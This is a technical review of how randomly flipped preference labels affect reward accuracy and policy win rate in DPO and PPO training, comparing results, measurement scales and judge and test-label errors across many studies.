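# How modest noise in preference labels can cause large losses in policy win rate

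## Flipped labels, reward accuracy and win rate

Developers train language models partly on comparisons, in which a person or another model reads two responses to the same prompt and labels one as better. Training then makes responses like the preferred one more probable. Some labels are wrong, and researchers measure the effect of such errors by flipping a share of the labels on purpose before training. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, did this with a small model and about 20,000 comparisons. When they flipped 30% of the labels, the share of held-out comparisons that the trained model ordered correctly fell from 66.7% to 65.3%. A judge also compared this model's responses with those of a model trained on the original labels, and preferred this model's responses on 34.5% of prompts, down from 50.0% without flipping.

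So the same flips lowered one measure by 1.4 points and the other by 15.5. Other experiments show a much smaller gap, and researchers explain it differently. Some attribute it to extreme noise rates and the measures themselves, some to optimization that compounds errors in the learned reward, and some to shrinking differences between rewards.

### From comparisons to a reward

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the basic procedure in three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons of responses and fit a reward model, a network that scores each response to a prompt with a single number. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses that score higher. In current practice, this preference training is one of several stages. Lambert places it between instruction tuning and reinforcement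 learning on tasks with checkable answers, and thinks it mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify.

The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, connects the labels to the numbers. For a prompt x and responses y₁ and y₂ with rewards r, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it in a form equivalent to

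P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give even odds. A difference of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of the label, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. Only the difference counts, so adding a constant to both rewards changes nothing. To fit the reward model, developers minimize

L = −E[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))],

where y_w is the response labelled as preferred and y_l is the other one. The difference inside the brackets is the reward margin. A flip swaps y_w and y_l, so the comparison now pushes the margin the wrong way (and flips in bulk tend to shrink margins generally).

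The formula already allows for some labels that favour the worse response. When the rewards differ by 1, 27% of labels do so. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) divide the reward difference by a noise scale to adjust the amount of this noise. These errors fall mostly on close pairs, whose two responses are nearly equal in true quality, whereas random flips are equally likely to affect close and lopsided pairs.

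### From a reward to a policy

The language model in training is the policy, written π: for each prompt, a probability distribution over responses. Simply maximizing the learned reward would let the policy wander into text on which the reward model is unreliable. The usual objective therefore charges for distance from the reference policy π_ref, the model from which preference training starts:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

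The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference, and β sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution,

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities sum to one. The best policy is the reference policy reweighted by an exponential of the reward. Suppose one response earns a reward 1 higher than another. With β = 0.5, the optimum multiplies the odds between them by e², about 7. With β = 0.1 the factor is e¹⁰, about 22,000. The size of a reward difference matters a great deal here, as well as its sign.

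Developers can't compute Z(x) for a language model, because it sums over every possible response, so they approximate the optimum with other methods. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method, the policy generates responses and the reward model scores them. The algorithm subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Best-of-N sampling draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, without changing the model's weights. It uses only the order of the rewards, so multiplying them all by the same positive number has no effect on it, though this can affect PPO at a fixed β.

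*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) compared reinforcement learning with best-of-N in a setting that many later experiments have reused. A gold reward model, which the experimenters treat as the truth, supplies the labels in place of human annotators. It can also score the finished policy, so the experimenters can detect over-optimization, where the learned reward keeps rising while true quality falls.

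Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method in the opening experiment, does without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for the optimum backwards, for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term depends on the prompt alone. It is the same for both responses in a comparison, so it cancels from the margin, and the Bradley–Terry loss becomes a loss on the policy itself:

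L_DPO = −E[log σ(β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))].

A policy trained this way defines an implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), up to a constant for each prompt. This reward rises as the policy makes a response more likely relative to the reference. The gradient gives the most weight to comparisons that the implicit reward ranks opposite to their labels. This concentrates training on the policy's mistakes when labels are correct, but it also gives a flipped comparison the most weight once the policy has learned the correct order.

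### What accuracy and win rate measure

Reward accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which the preferred response gets the higher reward (for DPO, the higher implicit reward). In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) formally define accuracy as the probability that the learned reward difference r(x, y) − r(x, y′) has the same sign as the true difference, so a margin of 0.01 in the right direction counts as much as a margin of 10.

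Reward accuracy doesn't measure the size of the margins between responses, which also affects the optimal policy. If all of a reward model's rewards are divided by 100, its accuracy stays the same. But with β = 0.1, a response that was ahead by 1 is now ahead by 0.01, so the optimal policy raises its relative odds by about 10% instead of multiplying them by 22,000. Developers often normalize rewards, which removes a uniform change of scale like this one but not a change that shrinks some margins more than others.

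Accuracy also depends on the comparisons in the test set. Razin and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning applies the reward model to the policy's own responses, which may be quite unlike those in a benchmark. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark, was much worse than accuracy on examples from the training prompts at predicting which reward model would train the better policy.

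Win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the policy's response to a named opponent's. (The name is a trap. *RewardUQ* (2026), for example, uses "win rate" for what is here called reward accuracy.) The number means nothing until one knows the opponent and the judge, and experiments on label noise differ in both:

- Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, compare the trained policy with the model from which training started, and a gold reward model is the judge.
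- Luo and colleagues use a policy trained by DPO on clean labels as the opponent, and a public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, as the judge.
- *PLC-DPO* (2026), whose benchmark Luo and colleagues reuse, reports its main noise test against DPO after a single pass through the clean data.
- *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) sets the policy against the preferred responses in the dataset, with GPT-4 as judge for its larger model.

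The meaning of a 50% win rate therefore depends on the opponent. It means that preference training achieved nothing if the opponent is the starting model, and that the flips did no harm if the opponent is a policy trained on clean labels. The same noisy policy could score well above 50% against the starting model and well below 50% against the clean-label policy. The length of the opponent's training also matters. In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, a policy trained with one pass of DPO on entirely clean labels won only 37.8% of the time against one trained with two passes.

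The judge can also introduce errors. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared 20 models and found that their ranking changed with the baseline, partly because judges can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In the sets of three models they tested, GPT-4-Turbo as judge gave such inconsistent verdicts on 4 to 8% of prompts, and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo did so on 21 to 23%. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that three recent open-weight judges reversed their verdict on 24 to 45% of items when the two responses were swapped.

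### Natural noise and injected flips

Real labels contain errors even before experimenters add any. Gao and colleagues count a label as noisy if it disagrees with the truth, which can be approximated by an expert's preference or a gold reward. The earlier estimates of the noise rate that they list range from 15% to about 41%, depending on the dataset and the labeller. For crowd workers on MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, the range is 19% to 37%.

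Newer estimates vary even more. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran Cleanlab, a tool that flags probable labelling errors, on five common datasets. It flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% of HelpSteer, 6.1% of UltraFeedback (the source of the comparisons in the opening experiment), 39% of HH-RLHF and 48% of SHP. These flags are not confirmed errors, and they apply to labels on single responses, so the percentages do not translate directly into shares of wrong comparisons.

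Disagreement between annotators also provides evidence of the error rate, though it overstates it. If two annotators each err independently with probability e on a two-way choice, they disagree with probability 2e(1 − e). Experts disagreed on about 29% of pairs in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026). Under this assumption, each expert's error rate would be near 17%. Jha reports that two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the items in MultiPref, a dataset that also allows ties. Where two experts agreed with each other and two crowd workers did too, the groups still chose opposite winners on 9.2% of items.

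Some of this noise may not be simple error. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. In PRISM, a large collection of human ratings, the median annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of these pairs. If people's preferences are that unstable, "the true preference" is partly an idealization, and so is any single figure for natural noise.

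Injected flips come on top of whatever noise is already there, but the two do not simply add, because flipping a wrong label makes it right. Let e be the natural noise rate and ε the flip rate, and suppose that the flips are independent of the existing errors, as they are when an experimenter picks comparisons at random. A label ends up wrong if it was wrong and escaped the flip, with probability e(1 − ε), or if it was right and got flipped, with probability (1 − e)ε. The total noise rate is the sum:

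η = e + ε − 2eε.

With 30% natural noise, flipping 10% of the labels raises the total noise by only four points, to 0.30 + 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.34. The formula can also be written as 1 − 2η = (1 − 2e)(1 − 2ε), where 1 − 2η is the surplus of right labels over wrong ones. A given flip rate always cuts this surplus by the same proportion.

The same flip rate can therefore produce very different total noise rates. Flipping 30% of labels brings total noise to about 32% in a dataset with 6% natural noise, and to about 46% in one with 39% natural noise, close to the 50% at which labels carry no information. When a gold reward supplies the labels, e is zero by construction and the flip rate is the total noise rate, so flipping 30% of labels results in less total noise than it would with human data.

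### Measuring amplification

Amplification here means that flipped labels reduce win rate by more than they reduce reward accuracy. The simplest measure is the win rate loss divided by the accuracy loss, both in percentage points. In the opening experiment, this is 15.5 / 1.4, or about 11. When the accuracy loss is this small, a small error in it changes the ratio a lot. Based on the spread across the three training runs at each flip rate, the accuracy loss has a standard error of roughly 0.3 points, and changing it by that much in either direction gives a ratio between about 9 and 14.

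Another weakness of percentage points is that they are harder to gain or lose near 0% and 100%. The alternative is to convert each share p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), before subtracting. Log-odds are easy to interpret for win rates because, under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of winning equal the difference in quality between the two responses. Xu and colleagues use the conversion this way for single prompts, but it is only an approximation for a win rate averaged over many prompts. In the opening experiment, accuracy falls by 0.06 in log-odds and win rate by 0.64, so the ratio is about 10 and the choice of scale hardly matters.

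The choice between percentage points and log-odds can matter a lot elsewhere, particularly when the opponent is weak and win rates start high. Suppose that flips lower accuracy from 70% to 65% and win rate from 95% to 90%. Both fall by 5 percentage points, so there is no amplification on that scale. In log-odds, accuracy falls by 0.23 and win rate by 0.75, more than three times as much.

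## What happened to accuracy and win rate in the same experiments

When Luo and colleagues flipped 30% of their labels, win rate fell by about eleven times as many points as accuracy did. Other groups have also flipped labels at known rates, but most of them tracked only one of the two measures, and their opponents and judges differ. A large ratio can come from a steep fall in win rate or from an accuracy that hardly moves, so it helps to look at each measure separately first.

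### How far win rate falls

Gao and colleagues tested the widest range of noise rates, corrupting between 5% and 50% of the preference labels. They used T5-Large (770 million parameters) on two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and replying as a helpful assistant (Anthropic-Helpful, part of the HH-RLHF data). They generated eight responses to each prompt with the starting model, paired these at random into four comparisons, and took the correct labels from a gold reward model with 11 billion parameters. After corrupting the labels, they trained with DPO at β = 0.5, repeating each experiment five to ten times with different random seeds. They used the same gold reward model to compare the finished policy with the starting model.

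Win rate fell slowly at first and then quickly as noise increased. Below 30% noise, another 10 points of noise lowered win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The policy still beat the starting model on more than half of the prompts at 45% noise, and dropped below half only at 50%. Besides random flips, the study tested two kinds of error that fall mostly on close pairs. These did about the same harm as random flips at the same noise rate.

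Gao and colleagues summarize these results in their abstract by warning that adding 10 percentage points of noise can lower the win rate by 30 percentage points. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) repeat the figure in *ROPO* without mentioning that it applies only near 50% noise. Below 30% noise, the measured loss was less than a third as large.

Liang and colleagues also ran their own experiments, with two larger models and three datasets, and flipped 20% or 40% of the labels. GPT-4 was the judge. For policies trained on UltraFeedback or Alpaca Comparison, the opponent was text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, on the prompts of the AlpacaEval benchmark. For TL;DR, it was the preferred summary in the dataset. These are the win rates of plain DPO, in percent:

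| Base model | Training data | No flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 |
| Mistral-7B | Alpaca Comparison | 69.8 | 68.3 | 65.8 |
| Mistral-7B | TL;DR | 63.0 | 56.8 | 49.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | UltraFeedback | 60.5 | 56.2 | 54.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | Alpaca Comparison | 51.1 | 46.1 | 44.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | TL;DR | 56.8 | 42.4 | 35.2 |

The headline loss for DPO, 14.4 points with 20% of labels flipped, is the largest of these six. The other five range from 1.5 to 6.2 points, and the smallest is within the sampling error of AlpacaEval, which has 805 prompts. The 90.6% baseline is the published score of Zephyr-7B-β, a public model trained with DPO, rather than a result from the paper's own runs.

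Even the 14.4-point loss seems to compare policies trained for different numbers of passes over the data. In a breakdown by epoch, the clean Llama-2-7B policy won 49.0% of TL;DR prompts after one pass and 53.6% after two, so the 56.8% in the main results presumably comes from the third. The 42.4% for the policy trained with flipped labels comes from the first. The loss is 6.6 points if both policies get one pass and 17.6 if both get three.

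Liang and colleagues contrast DPO's 14.4-point drop with a drop of at most 5.0 points for IPO, a variant of DPO that uses a squared loss instead of a logistic one. But these worst cases come from different base models. IPO's 5.0-point drop was with Mistral-7B on TL;DR, where DPO dropped 6.2 points. At 40% flips in that same setting, IPO dropped 16.8 points and DPO dropped 13.4.

The decline also has a different shape than in the T5 experiments. In four of the six cases, win rate fell less between 20% and 40% flips than it did over the first 20%. Gao and colleagues found that win rate fell faster as noise increased, though their steepest decline starts at 40%, the highest noise level Liang and colleagues tested.

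### How far accuracy falls

Accuracy losses vary more than win rate losses. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, trained reward models with 3 billion parameters on three datasets. With 20% of the labels flipped, the model trained on HH-RLHF lost 1.6 points on held-out comparisons from the same dataset and less than 1 point on RewardBench, a benchmark that covers chat, reasoning and safety. The model trained on UltraFeedback lost 5.3 points on held-out comparisons from its own dataset. The model trained on the carefully filtered Skywork-Reward data lost 14.4 points on RewardBench, and 23.3 points when 40% of the labels were flipped. A 5-point fall in win rate would therefore be strong amplification compared with the smallest of these accuracy losses, but no amplification compared with the largest.

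DPO policies also have an accuracy, that of their implicit reward. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, measured it for Pythia-2.8B, which they trained on about 170,000 dialogues from Anthropic's HH data. Kong, Xu and colleagues, in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, did so for two models. One of their datasets was Golden HH, a version of the HH data with better preferred responses, and the other was OASST1, a collection of assistant conversations. The table puts their results next to those on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, with accuracy in percent at each flip rate:

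| Study and reward | Training data | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, reward model | HH-RLHF | 68.1 | – | 66.5 | – | 60.0 |
| Wu and colleagues, DPO | HH-RLHF | 63.6 | 62.3 | 61.3 | 58.5 | 55.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues, reward model | UltraFeedback | 72.6 | – | 67.3 | – | 62.6 |
| Luo and colleagues, DPO, two passes | UltraFeedback | 66.7 | 65.5 | 64.8 | 65.3 | – |
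| Kong and colleagues, reward model (Llama-2-7B) | Golden HH | – | 96.6 | 92.7 | 90.2 | 86.3 |
| Kong and colleagues, DPO (Llama-2-7B) | Golden HH | – | 92.5 | 82.6 | 68.5 | 53.2 |
| Kong and colleagues, DPO (phi-2) | OASST1 | – | 66.9 | 62.6 | 58.4 | 52.4 |

With 40% of labels flipped on HH-RLHF, the separate reward model lost 8.1 points of accuracy and the DPO policy lost 8.4. On Golden HH, DPO lost far more accuracy than a reward model and fell almost to chance, so its accuracy doesn't always hold up when labels are wrong. On UltraFeedback, DPO lost less than the reward model at 20% flips, 1.9 points against 5.3, but those figures come from two studies with different base models and training settings, so they are weak evidence about DPO itself.

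Kong and colleagues don't report a separate win rate alongside these accuracies. They once call the DPO measure a "winning rate", but its values approach 50% as the labels become random, as an accuracy would. Their results still matter for amplification, because a policy whose accuracy has fallen by 39 points has little room for an even larger fall in win rate.

### Both measures on the same DPO policies

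The cleanest test measures accuracy and win rate on the same policies, which Luo and colleagues did at three flip rates. They started from a Qwen2.5-1.5B model already fine-tuned to follow instructions and trained a small set of added weights (LoRA) with β = 0.01, using three seeds at each flip rate. The judge compared responses to 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and ties counted as half a win.

After two passes over the data, win rate against clean-label DPO fell from 50.0% to 45.9% with 10% of labels flipped, 41.7% with 20% and 34.5% with 30%. Accuracy fell by 1.2, 1.9 and 1.4 points at the same flip rates. The drop in win rate, in points, was therefore 3.4 times the drop in accuracy at 10% flips, 4.4 times at 20% and 11 times at 30%. Based on the spread across seeds, the ratio at 10% has a standard error of about 0.9, so win rate clearly fell further than accuracy even at that flip rate.

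It is less certain that the ratio of win-rate loss to accuracy loss jumped to 11 than that win rate fell more than accuracy. When the share of flipped labels rose from 20% to 30%, accuracy went up by half a point, which could easily be chance, while win rate fell another 7.2 points. If accuracy had stayed the same, the ratio at 30% flips would be about 8.

After a single pass, accuracy rose with the flip rate, from 64.7% on clean labels to 65.9% at 30% flips, while win rate fell from 37.8% to 26.4%. Win rate was still measured against DPO trained for two passes on clean labels. Because accuracy didn't fall, the ratio of win-rate loss to accuracy loss is meaningless here, but the two measures diverged more than in the two-pass runs.

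With 10% of labels flipped, the policies trained for one and two passes both have an accuracy of 65.5%, but they win 33.6% and 45.9% of the time. Across all eight combinations of flip rate and training length, the correlation between average accuracy and average win rate is only about 0.2. Luo and colleagues remark that accuracy does not track the quality of the generated text in their experiment.

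Wu and colleagues got a very different result. They had GPT-4 compare the policy's responses with the dataset's preferred responses on single-turn dialogues from the test set. Flipping 40% of the labels lowered win rate by 5.4 points, from 54.4% to 49.0%, and accuracy by 8.4 points. Win rate fell about 0.6 times as much as accuracy, the reverse of amplification. The published table includes no spread across training runs, and losing another 3 points of win rate would have made the two losses equal. The result is therefore better evidence against strong amplification than for a real reversal.

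The two studies contradict each other less directly than they seem to, because the clean baseline is the only flip rate at which both report a win rate. Luo and colleagues stopped at 30% flips. Wu and colleagues measured accuracy at 10%, 20% and 30%, but they report win rates only for 0% and 40%.

### A separate reward model and PPO

With PPO, flipped labels affect the policy through a separate reward model, whose accuracy is the one to compare with win rate. Zhang and colleagues simulated this by training one reward model on clean labels and another with 30% of the labels flipped, then using PPO to train a policy against each. The policy trained with the clean reward model had a win rate of 74.3%. The other policy's win rate was 48.7%, or 25.6 percentage points lower.

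The two win rates add up to 123%, so they can't come from a direct comparison between the two policies, although a figure caption presents them that way. Zhang and colleagues don't name another opponent in their account of the simulation. In their general description of metrics, they compare policies with the target responses from supervised fine-tuning and use GPT-4 as the judge, and they probably did the same here.

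The accuracy of the noisy reward model is also missing, because the main results skip 30% flips. On HH-RLHF, accuracy was 1.6 points below the clean level at 20% flips and 8.1 points below it at 40%. The loss at 30% is presumably between these, which puts the ratio between 3 and 16. The DPO policies of Wu and colleagues, trained on the same kind of data, lost 5.1 points of accuracy at 30% flips. A similar loss here would give a ratio of about 5. This looks like clear amplification across the whole range, provided that the reward models in the simulation resemble those in the main results. However, the accuracies cover all of HH-RLHF, while the win rates cover only its helpfulness prompts.

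DPO's win rate fell only slightly in the same paper. With 20% of labels flipped, its win rate against the fine-tuning targets fell by 2.5 points on Anthropic-Helpful (86.0% to 83.5%) and by 1.5 points on Anthropic-Harmless (71.0% to 69.5%), with ties counted as half. The closest available accuracy figure comes from the separate reward model trained on HH-RLHF, which lost 1.6 points at the same flip rate. The win-rate losses are therefore 1.6 and 0.9 times the accuracy loss, and neither ratio is distinguishable from 1. All four win rates are multiples of half a point, which suggests a test of only 100 or 200 prompts. With so few prompts, chance alone could produce changes of this size.

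The difference between PPO and DPO may not fully explain this contrast, because the flip rates also differ (30% against 20%) and ties may be counted differently.

### The paired results

The table below lists every case in which an accuracy loss can be compared with a win rate loss, both in percentage points. For Zhang and colleagues' policies, accuracy is that of a reward model trained separately on HH-RLHF.

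| Policies | Flip rate | Accuracy (%) | Win rate (%) | Accuracy loss | Win rate loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, DPO, two passes | 10% | 66.7 → 65.5 | 50.0 → 45.9 | 1.2 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| Same | 20% | 66.7 → 64.8 | 50.0 → 41.7 | 1.9 | 8.3 | 4.4 |
| Same | 30% | 66.7 → 65.3 | 50.0 → 34.5 | 1.4 | 15.5 | 11 |
| Luo and colleagues, DPO, one pass | 10% | 64.7 → 65.5 | 37.8 → 33.6 | gain of 0.8 | 4.2 | – |
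| Same | 20% | 64.7 → 65.7 | 37.8 → 30.1 | gain of 1.0 | 7.7 | – |
| Same | 30% | 64.7 → 65.9 | 37.8 → 26.4 | gain of 1.2 | 11.4 | – |
| Zhang and colleagues, DPO, Helpful | 20% | 68.1 → 66.5 | 86.0 → 83.5 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues, DPO, Harmless | 20% | 68.1 → 66.5 | 71.0 → 69.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues, PPO, Helpful | 30% | 68.1 → between 66.5 and 60.0 | 74.3 → 48.7 | 1.6 to 8.1 | 25.6 | 3 to 16 |
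| Wu and colleagues, DPO | 40% | 63.6 → 55.2 | 54.4 → 49.0 | 8.4 | 5.4 | 0.6 |

Evidence at low flip rates is thin. At 10%, the table contains only the policies of Luo and colleagues. *PLC-DPO* includes tests at 5% and 10% flips, but they use noise-robust variants of DPO, and the paper doesn't report accuracies for them. Its main noise test also uses Vicuna, a set of 80 questions on which random variation between training runs is a serious problem. In a check without flips, the experimenters trained DPO with three seeds and compared the results with the policy from one of those seeds. The average win rate on Vicuna was 41.3%, with a standard deviation of 7.8 points. On UltraFeedback prompts, the standard deviation was 3.1 points. A single run on Vicuna could easily miss a loss like the 4.1 points at 10% flips. Luo and colleagues could detect it because they trained three policies at each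 flip rate, used 2,000 prompts and averaged over three clean-label opponents.

Amplification appears at every flip rate that Luo and colleagues tested, and very probably in the PPO simulation at 30%. It is absent from the DPO policies of Wu and colleagues at 40%, and the DPO results of Zhang and colleagues at 20% are too close to tell. Amplification does not reliably increase with the flip rate, since the highest flip rate in the table has the lowest ratio. In the DPO results, the gap is large against a policy trained on clean labels and small or reversed against responses from a dataset. But the PPO policies lost 25.6 points, probably also against dataset responses, so the type of opponent doesn't explain all the cases either.

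## The view that the gap comes from extreme noise rates and from the measures

Flipped labels may have no special effect on policies. The large reported losses might come from noise rates that few datasets reach, or from comparing two measures that have different scales and their own errors. No group of researchers defends this whole position, but several papers support parts of it, and together they make a fairly strong case.

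### The headline figure

Like *ROPO*, *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) repeats the warning by Gao and colleagues that a 10-point increase in noise can lower win rate by 30 points, without saying that it applies only near 50% noise. It uses the figure to motivate FA-DPO, a noise-robust variant of DPO. It also changes percentage points to percent, so a "10% increase" in flipping brings a "30% decrease" in performance. Taken literally, a 10% increase on a noise rate of 40% is only four points.

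The fall is steep near 50% because the surplus of right labels over wrong ones shrinks to zero there. At a total noise rate η, that surplus is 1 − 2η as a share of all labels, so developers need roughly 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many comparisons to recover the same signal as they would without noise. That is 1.6 times as many at 10% noise, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%. At 50%, right and wrong labels are equally common, so no amount of data can recover the signal.

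Real datasets already contain errors, though, so flipping a modest share of labels can be enough to reach the noise rates where win rate falls steeply. Gao and colleagues list natural noise rates of around 36% for reward models on Meta's helpfulness and safety data, and flipping 20% of such labels would bring the total noise rate to about 42%.

But a high total noise rate explains only why win rate falls quickly, not why accuracy holds up, and Gao and colleagues did not measure accuracy. The paired experiments also show the opposite of what this explanation predicts. Wu and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in HH-RLHF, and they argue that the dataset already had errors, because their noise-robust method beat DPO even without flips. Total noise was therefore above 40%, yet win rate fell less than accuracy. (Existing errors may also have weakened their unflipped baseline, so that the flips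 reduced win rate less.) Luo and colleagues found amplification with only 10% of labels flipped. Total noise there would be about 15% if 6% of the original labels were wrong, and 30% if a quarter were.

### Training that tolerates heavy noise

Some kinds of training seem to work despite a lot of noise. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics problems with PPO. A program compared each final answer with a reference and gave a reward of 1 or 0. For each question, they reversed the rewards of all the sampled answers with a fixed probability. When that probability was 40%, the model's accuracy on the MATH-500 test rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards, and training collapsed only when the probability was 50%.

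Flips at 40% leave a fifth of the signal, here as in preference data. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of unreliable reward checkers, explain why that can be enough. Many of these methods sample a group of answers to each question and score each answer relative to the group's average. Random errors then multiply the average learning signal by

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻,

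where ρ⁺ is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts and ρ⁻ the share of right answers that it rejects. While J is positive, the policy still learns in the right direction, only more slowly. Rad, Filom and colleagues, in *Rate or Fate?*, study when errors merely slow learning and when they reverse it. In their analysis, as Gupta and Joshi describe it, learning drifts at J = 0 and collapses below it.

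Training on labelled comparisons differs from this in several ways:

- With a checker, the policy keeps writing new answers and receiving new rewards, so random errors can average out. Lv and colleagues show 150 training steps of 128 questions each, about a third of their 57,000 problems. A DPO comparison has one label, and a second pass over the data repeats the same error.
- Some errors cancel within a group. *X-Coder* (2026), on training models for competitive programming, points out that eight answers to one problem share the same tests, so a faulty test that shifts all their rewards equally has little effect on their relative scores. A flipped comparison reverses the order of its only two responses.
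- Much of the gain in mathematics may not depend on correct rewards. When Lv and colleagues rewarded phrases such as "First I need to" without checking any answers, accuracy still peaked at 70.2% before declining. They infer that training mostly brings out reasoning that the model learned earlier.

The measures also differ. Lv and colleagues compare a gain of 67 points with one of 71, so the noisy policy looks good because the starting point was so low. DPO also looks tolerant of noise by that measure, since Gao and colleagues' policies still beat their starting model at 45% noise.

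The tolerance also does not extend to all models. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips in the same study. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers with the model's most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on new problems when almost all the answers were wrong, while Llama models earned high training rewards but did worse on new problems. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found a similar split, depending on how well the model already suited the task.

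In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) dispute the tolerance to noise more directly. They mainly criticize an earlier experiment in which a model trained on supposedly 100% wrong answers came within 5% of one trained on correct answers. They rechecked that dataset with GPT-5 Pro and by hand, and found that at least 16% of the "wrong" answers were right. After they removed those, the model trained on wrong answers scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct answers, and did about as well as one rewarded only for the answer's format. They also object that Lv and colleagues flip rewards at random, whereas real checkers apply fixed rules.

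This is a good objection to the claim that data quality hardly matters, but a weaker one to the claim that training tolerates moderate noise. Zhu and Kang themselves found a loss of only 1.5 points with 10% wrong answers. Their percentages also measure wrong reference answers, not flipped labels. If half the reference answers are wrong, the model can still learn from the other half, but flipping half of all two-way labels leaves no information.

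*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger evidence against general tolerance. In its experiments, the reward of each answer was flipped independently. With 30% of wrong answers accepted and 40% of right ones rejected, Qwen3-4B scored 24.9% on mathematics problems, compared with 52.2% without the noise. Llama-3.2-3B's score barely changed. El Mansouri and colleagues also prove, for an idealized version of training, that a fixed KL penalty makes the policy settle at a lower accuracy when rewards are noisy, so longer training would not recover the loss. Preference training normally has such a penalty. Gupta and Joshi caution that part of the measured loss may come from the lack of clipping, a common limit on the size of policy updates. Restoring clipping in a short test raised the noisy score by about 6 points.

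Lv and colleagues also ran an experiment much closer to preference training. They trained reward models on HelpSteer3, a set of human-rated responses to open-ended questions, and used versions with 85%, 75% and 65% accuracy to train policies. GPT-4o then compared the policies on 200 prompts. The policy from the 85% model beat the one from the 75% model by 4 percentage points (wins minus losses) and the one from the 65% model by 25 points. If ties count as half a win, the weaker policies had win rates of 48% and 37.5% against it, which are 2 and 12.5 points below an even 50%. Accuracy was 10 and 20 points lower, so win rate fell less than accuracy in both cases. But the reward models differed in how much training they had received, not in how many labels were flipped, so this shows only that a loss in accuracy need not bring a larger loss in win rate.

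### Errors in the test labels and in the judge

Held-out comparisons have labelling errors too, and these make accuracy losses look smaller. Suppose that a share e of the test labels is wrong and that the model's true accuracy is a. The model gets credit when it and the label are both right, and also when both are wrong:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a.

If e, the share of wrong test labels, is 25%, a true fall in accuracy from 80% to 70% is measured as a fall from 65% to 60%. The measured loss is half the true one, so the ratio of win rate loss to accuracy loss doubles. A test set called "clean", as in Luo and colleagues' work, may have no injected flips but still contain the original labeling errors.

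The formula also limits how much of the gap wrong test labels can explain. If a share e of the test labels is wrong at random, even a perfect model can't score above 1 − e. The clean-label policy of Luo and colleagues scored 66.7%, so at most a third of their test labels can be wrong if the errors are random. At that limit, the policy would have to order every comparison correctly, which is hard to believe, and the true accuracy losses would be three times the measured ones. The accuracy loss would then be 3.6 points with 10% of training labels flipped, close to the 4.1-point loss in win rate, but only 4.2 points with 30% flipped, still far below the 15.5-point loss in win rate.

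However, natural errors fall mostly on close pairs. If flips also reduce the model's accuracy mainly on those pairs, the test understates the loss by more than the formula implies.

Judge errors affect win rate in the same way that bad test labels affect accuracy. A judge that randomly picks the worse response on a share j of prompts pulls every win rate towards 50% and multiplies losses by 1 − 2j. Wu and colleagues cite agreement of over 80% between GPT-4 and people. If GPT-4 were wrong on 20% of prompts, a true loss of 10 points would appear as 6. A fair comparison corrects accuracy for bad test labels and win rate for judge errors. If the two error rates are equal, these corrections cancel in the ratio of percentage points lost in win rate to those lost in accuracy.

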